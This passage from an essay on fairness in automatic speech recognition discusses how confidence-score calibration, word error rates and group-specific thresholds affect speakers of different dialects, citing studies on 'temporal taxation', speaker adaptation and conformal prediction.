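If two groups have the same $v$ and $f$ but different $p$, their $m$ must also differ. Suppose that in both groups 97% of accepted words are right and the recogniser flags 10% of right words. For 10,000 words from each group, the results are as follows.

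| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Right words accepted | 8,550 | 7,650 |
| Right words flagged | 950 | 850 |
| Wrong words accepted | 264 | 237 |
| Wrong words flagged | 236 | 1,263 |
| Share of errors that pass unflagged | 53% | 16% |
| Share of all words flagged | 12% | 21% |

*Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* (2021) describes the same pattern in hiring, college admissions and lending, where groups with better average outcomes typically have higher false positive rates. Here, the system transcribes more of group A's words correctly, and it accepts a larger share of its errors on that group as correct.

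### Which equality would a reviewer want?

If a reviewer corrects every flagged word, 264 errors remain in A's transcripts and 237 in B's, which is nearly equal. The recogniser might seem unfair to A because more than half of A's errors escape review, but A had only 500 errors to begin with, against B's 1,500.

A reviewer would want accepted words to be equally accurate in both groups, because they must choose which words to leave unchecked before knowing which are wrong. In the example, 3% of accepted words are wrong in both groups. If the recogniser instead accepted 53% of B's errors (793 words), to match A, and still flagged 10% of B's correct words, about 9.4% of B's accepted words would be wrong.

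Reviewing the same share of each group's words would not work either. Flagging 12% of B's words, as the recogniser does for A, would leave about 310 errors even if every flagged word were wrong.

Calibration within each group helps the reviewer, because the same score then means the same risk of error for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues point out that without it, a decision-maker has a reason to treat people with the same score differently according to their group. But Chouldechova notes that calibrated scores can still give unequal results above a threshold. For example, if the scores are calibrated and all the words accepted unchecked scored 0.99 for A and 0.90 for B, 1% of A's accepted words would be wrong and 10% of B's. Equalising these rates may take a different threshold for each group, an approach that Baumann, Hannák and Heitz (2022) study for decisions in general.

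The example also assumes that the scores catch 84% of B's errors but only 47% of A's. Suppose instead that the scores separated right words from wrong ones no better for B than for A, and followed normal curves with equal spread. For 97% of B's accepted words to be right, the recogniser would then have to flag about 61% of B's right words, and two thirds of B's words overall. Because the recogniser is less accurate for B, making accepted words equally reliable for both groups means flagging many of B's right words.

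In criminal justice, Chouldechova treats the rate of reoffending as outside the control of a risk score's designer. But for a speech recogniser, the corresponding rate is its own accuracy, which depends on how developers build it. A developer who made accuracy equal across groups would remove the conflict between the criteria. In *Temporal Taxation Compounds Under Post-Training Compression of Whisper Models* (2026), Ginjala, Fosler-Lussier and colleagues pruned Whisper-large-v3, removing half of the weights in its main layers to make it cheaper to run. On Fair-Speech, the word error rate rose by 7.9 points for Black speakers and 0.4 points for Asian speakers. Distillation, which trains a smaller model to imitate a larger one, narrowed the gaps between groups in 21 of 27 comparisons.

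### Who bears the cost of low confidence?

A lower score can help or harm a speaker, depending on what the system does with it. In the clinic example, correcting B's scores from 0.90 to 0.82 sends those words to the receptionist, so the clinic pays for the extra work and B's callers get better transcripts. An automated line might instead ask callers to repeat any word scored below 0.85, or refuse the request. The correction would then make the service worse for B's callers, even though the recogniser had transcribed 82% of those words correctly.

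Choi and Choi (2025), in *Fairness of Automatic Speech Recognition*, use the term "temporal taxation" for the extra time some speakers spend dealing with recognition errors. They assume that noticing an error, repeating the words and checking the result takes 10 to 15 seconds, and estimate that a five-minute customer service call could take speakers of African American English two to three minutes longer. They also give the example of two people who both order a pizza by voice, one in 30 seconds and the other in three minutes. Comparing task completion rates would not show this difference.

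Ginjala and colleagues turn this idea into a formula that multiplies the word error rate by the speaking rate and an assumed correction time per error. At five seconds per error, Black speakers would spend 30 seconds more than Asian speakers correcting each minute of speech with Whisper-large-v3, and 64 seconds more with the pruned version. The five seconds is a guess, and people don't correct every error. But pruning would roughly double the gap whatever the correction time per error, as long as it was the same for everyone.

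A similar calculation shows how much work confidence scores could add for speakers. Suppose people spoke 90 words a minute, and the system in the table above asked them to confirm every flagged word, at five seconds each. A's speakers would spend about 53 seconds confirming words for every minute of speech, and B's about 95. Around 40% of the questions to B's speakers would be about words that were already right. A formula based only on errors leaves out this additional burden.

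Professional transcribers and researchers can face the same problem. In *Context-sensitive evaluation of automatic speech recognition* (2021), Markl and Lai used Google's recogniser to transcribe 13 audio diaries from the Edinburgh area. The transcripts of less fluent speakers and some second-language speakers took so much more work to correct that this might cancel the benefit of using a recogniser.

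### How speakers adapt

In *This Wasn't Made for Me*, Liang and Wassink (2026) surveyed 215 people from four US communities whose dialects are scarce in training data, including Black speakers in Atlanta and Native American speakers in Tucson. When a recogniser failed, 83% repeated themselves, 27% imitated the voice assistant's way of speaking and 22% asked someone else to operate the device. One participant from the Gulf Coast said, "I put on my white voice when I use it". An Atlanta participant reported feeling "inadequate speaking my own first language".

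Half of the participants also said they stopped using the technology. Liang and Wassink interpret this as giving it up completely, but the question was about how people cope when a system fails, and all the participants were regular users of voice technology. Some may have meant that they gave up only on that occasion. The survey had no comparison group of mainstream speakers, who also repeat themselves to machines, so it can't show how much of this effort is due to dialect.

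In an earlier two-week diary study, *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021), 28 of 30 African American users also said they changed how they spoke to be understood. The researchers had chosen people who already blamed errors on their way of speaking, so the share among all African American users is probably lower. *It’s Kind of Like Code-Switching* reports the same kind of adjustment among older Black adults who used a voice assistant to look for health information.

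Users sometimes welcome extra questions. One of the diary participants described an awkward moment when Siri called the wrong person, and wished it had said the name aloud first. One question before a phone call takes little time and can prevent a mistake, but a question about every tenth word would make dictation useless. A designer could therefore set the threshold for asking according to how much harm an error would do.

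Adaptation also complicates calibration. If people speak closer to the standard dialect when they talk to a machine, confidence scores calibrated on relaxed interviews may be too low for their voice commands, and scores calibrated on voice commands may be too high for their natural speech in a recorded meeting. People who have given up on the technology leave no recordings, so calibrating on customer data would miss some of the people it serves worst. These are inferences, since none of these studies measured confidence scores.

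### Should a correction depend on the speaker's group?

The main argument for correcting each group separately is that a known error otherwise remains, as it did with a single temperature in the clinic example. Omitting group labels doesn't fix the error, and *Affirmative Action vs. Affirmative Information* reaches the same conclusion about predictions in hiring and lending. It recommends collecting more information about people instead of removing demographic variables.

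A recogniser can't ignore accent as easily as an employer can delete the ethnicity field from an application form, because a voice carries words, accent and identity in the same sound. Lin and colleagues warn that simple attempts to remove the sensitive information often make a speech system perform worse.

The practical objection is that group labels are often missing. Markl and Lai note that several widely used speech collections, including Common Voice, do not record speakers' race. A company could ask customers which group they belong to or guess from their voices. Guessing creates a record of something the caller never chose to disclose, which the company could later use for other purposes. In the survey by Liang and Wassink, 75.5% of participants said they would give voice samples to improve recognition and 6.6% said no, but willingness to give a sample does not imply consent to having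 a company classify one's ethnicity on every call.

The moral objection is that applying a group correction means judging people by category. Choi and Choi define disrespect as reducing people to examples of a category instead of recognising them as individuals. They direct this charge at recognisers that persistently mishear a dialect, but it could also apply to a system that lowers a caller's scores because other people with the same accent were misheard. The objection has some force because speakers within a group vary. Among the six speakers of Scottish English in the diaries, the word error rate ranged from 21% to 89%. Unless the recogniser's confidence already varied in the same way, a correction based on the group's average would be too harsh for some speakers and too mild for others.

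Correction by group seems easiest to defend when a low score sends the transcript to staff, because a mistaken correction then wastes a little of the company's time. It is much harder to defend when a low score leads to refusal. A developer could avoid some of the problem by letting callers choose a dialect setting, or by fitting the correction to each caller's earlier calls. The second option needs consent and corrected transcripts from each caller, so it would suit a dictation program better than a clinic's telephone line.

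### Equal coverage can bring unequal benefits

In *Beyond Procedure*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested whether adjusting outputs for each group leads to fairer decisions. They used conformal prediction, which gives a list of possible answers instead of one answer with a score. They compared a shared cut-off for including an answer with separate cut-offs for each group. The separate cut-offs ensure that every group's lists contain the right answer equally often. The tasks were to identify a person's occupation from a photograph or a short biography, an emotion from a voice recording, and an income bracket from census data. The groups differed in age, gender or race.

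The study measured each group's gain from the lists by dividing the odds of a correct decision with a list by the odds without one, then compared the groups that gained most and least. For example, if lists raised accuracy from 50% to 75% for one group and from 50% to 67% for another, the odds would rise threefold and twofold, so the first group's gain would be 50% larger.

A language model made most of the decisions, because human trials are expensive. To check the model, Liu and colleagues compared its results with those of a 2025 trial in which people did three of the four tasks. The table shows the gap in benefit between the group that gained most and the group that gained least.

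| Task | People, shared cut-off | People, separate cut-offs | Language model, shared cut-off | Language model, separate cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation from photograph | 26% | 51% | 9.0% | 38% |
| Occupation from biography | 12% | 33% | 6.9% | 8.1% |
| Emotion from voice | 1.0% | 28% | 11% | 79% |

Separate cut-offs made the benefit less equal in all three tasks, for people as well as for the language model. The likely reason is that groups that are difficult for the model need longer lists to include the right answer equally often, and longer lists are less help in choosing. Across five methods and all four tasks, benefits tended to be less equal when coverage was more equal, and more equal when list lengths were. Liu and colleagues advise against setting cut-offs by demographic group. They found a better balance by grouping similar answers, such as occupations that are about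 equally hard to recognise, and using the same cut-offs for everyone.

The human results make the conclusion fairly convincing for these tasks, but the language model is only a rough guide to the size of the effect. A weakness of the measure is that it compares gains rather than final accuracy and ignores which group gained more. It would rate lists that helped nobody as perfectly fair and lists that helped a disadvantaged group catch up as unfair. On the biographies, the methods that adjusted for groups produced the least equal gains but also the largest overall improvement in accuracy.

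The study did not test accents or confidence scores, and recalibrating a score does not lengthen a list. But the same trade-off would apply to the clinic's telephone menu, where a separate cut-off gave group B's callers longer lists.
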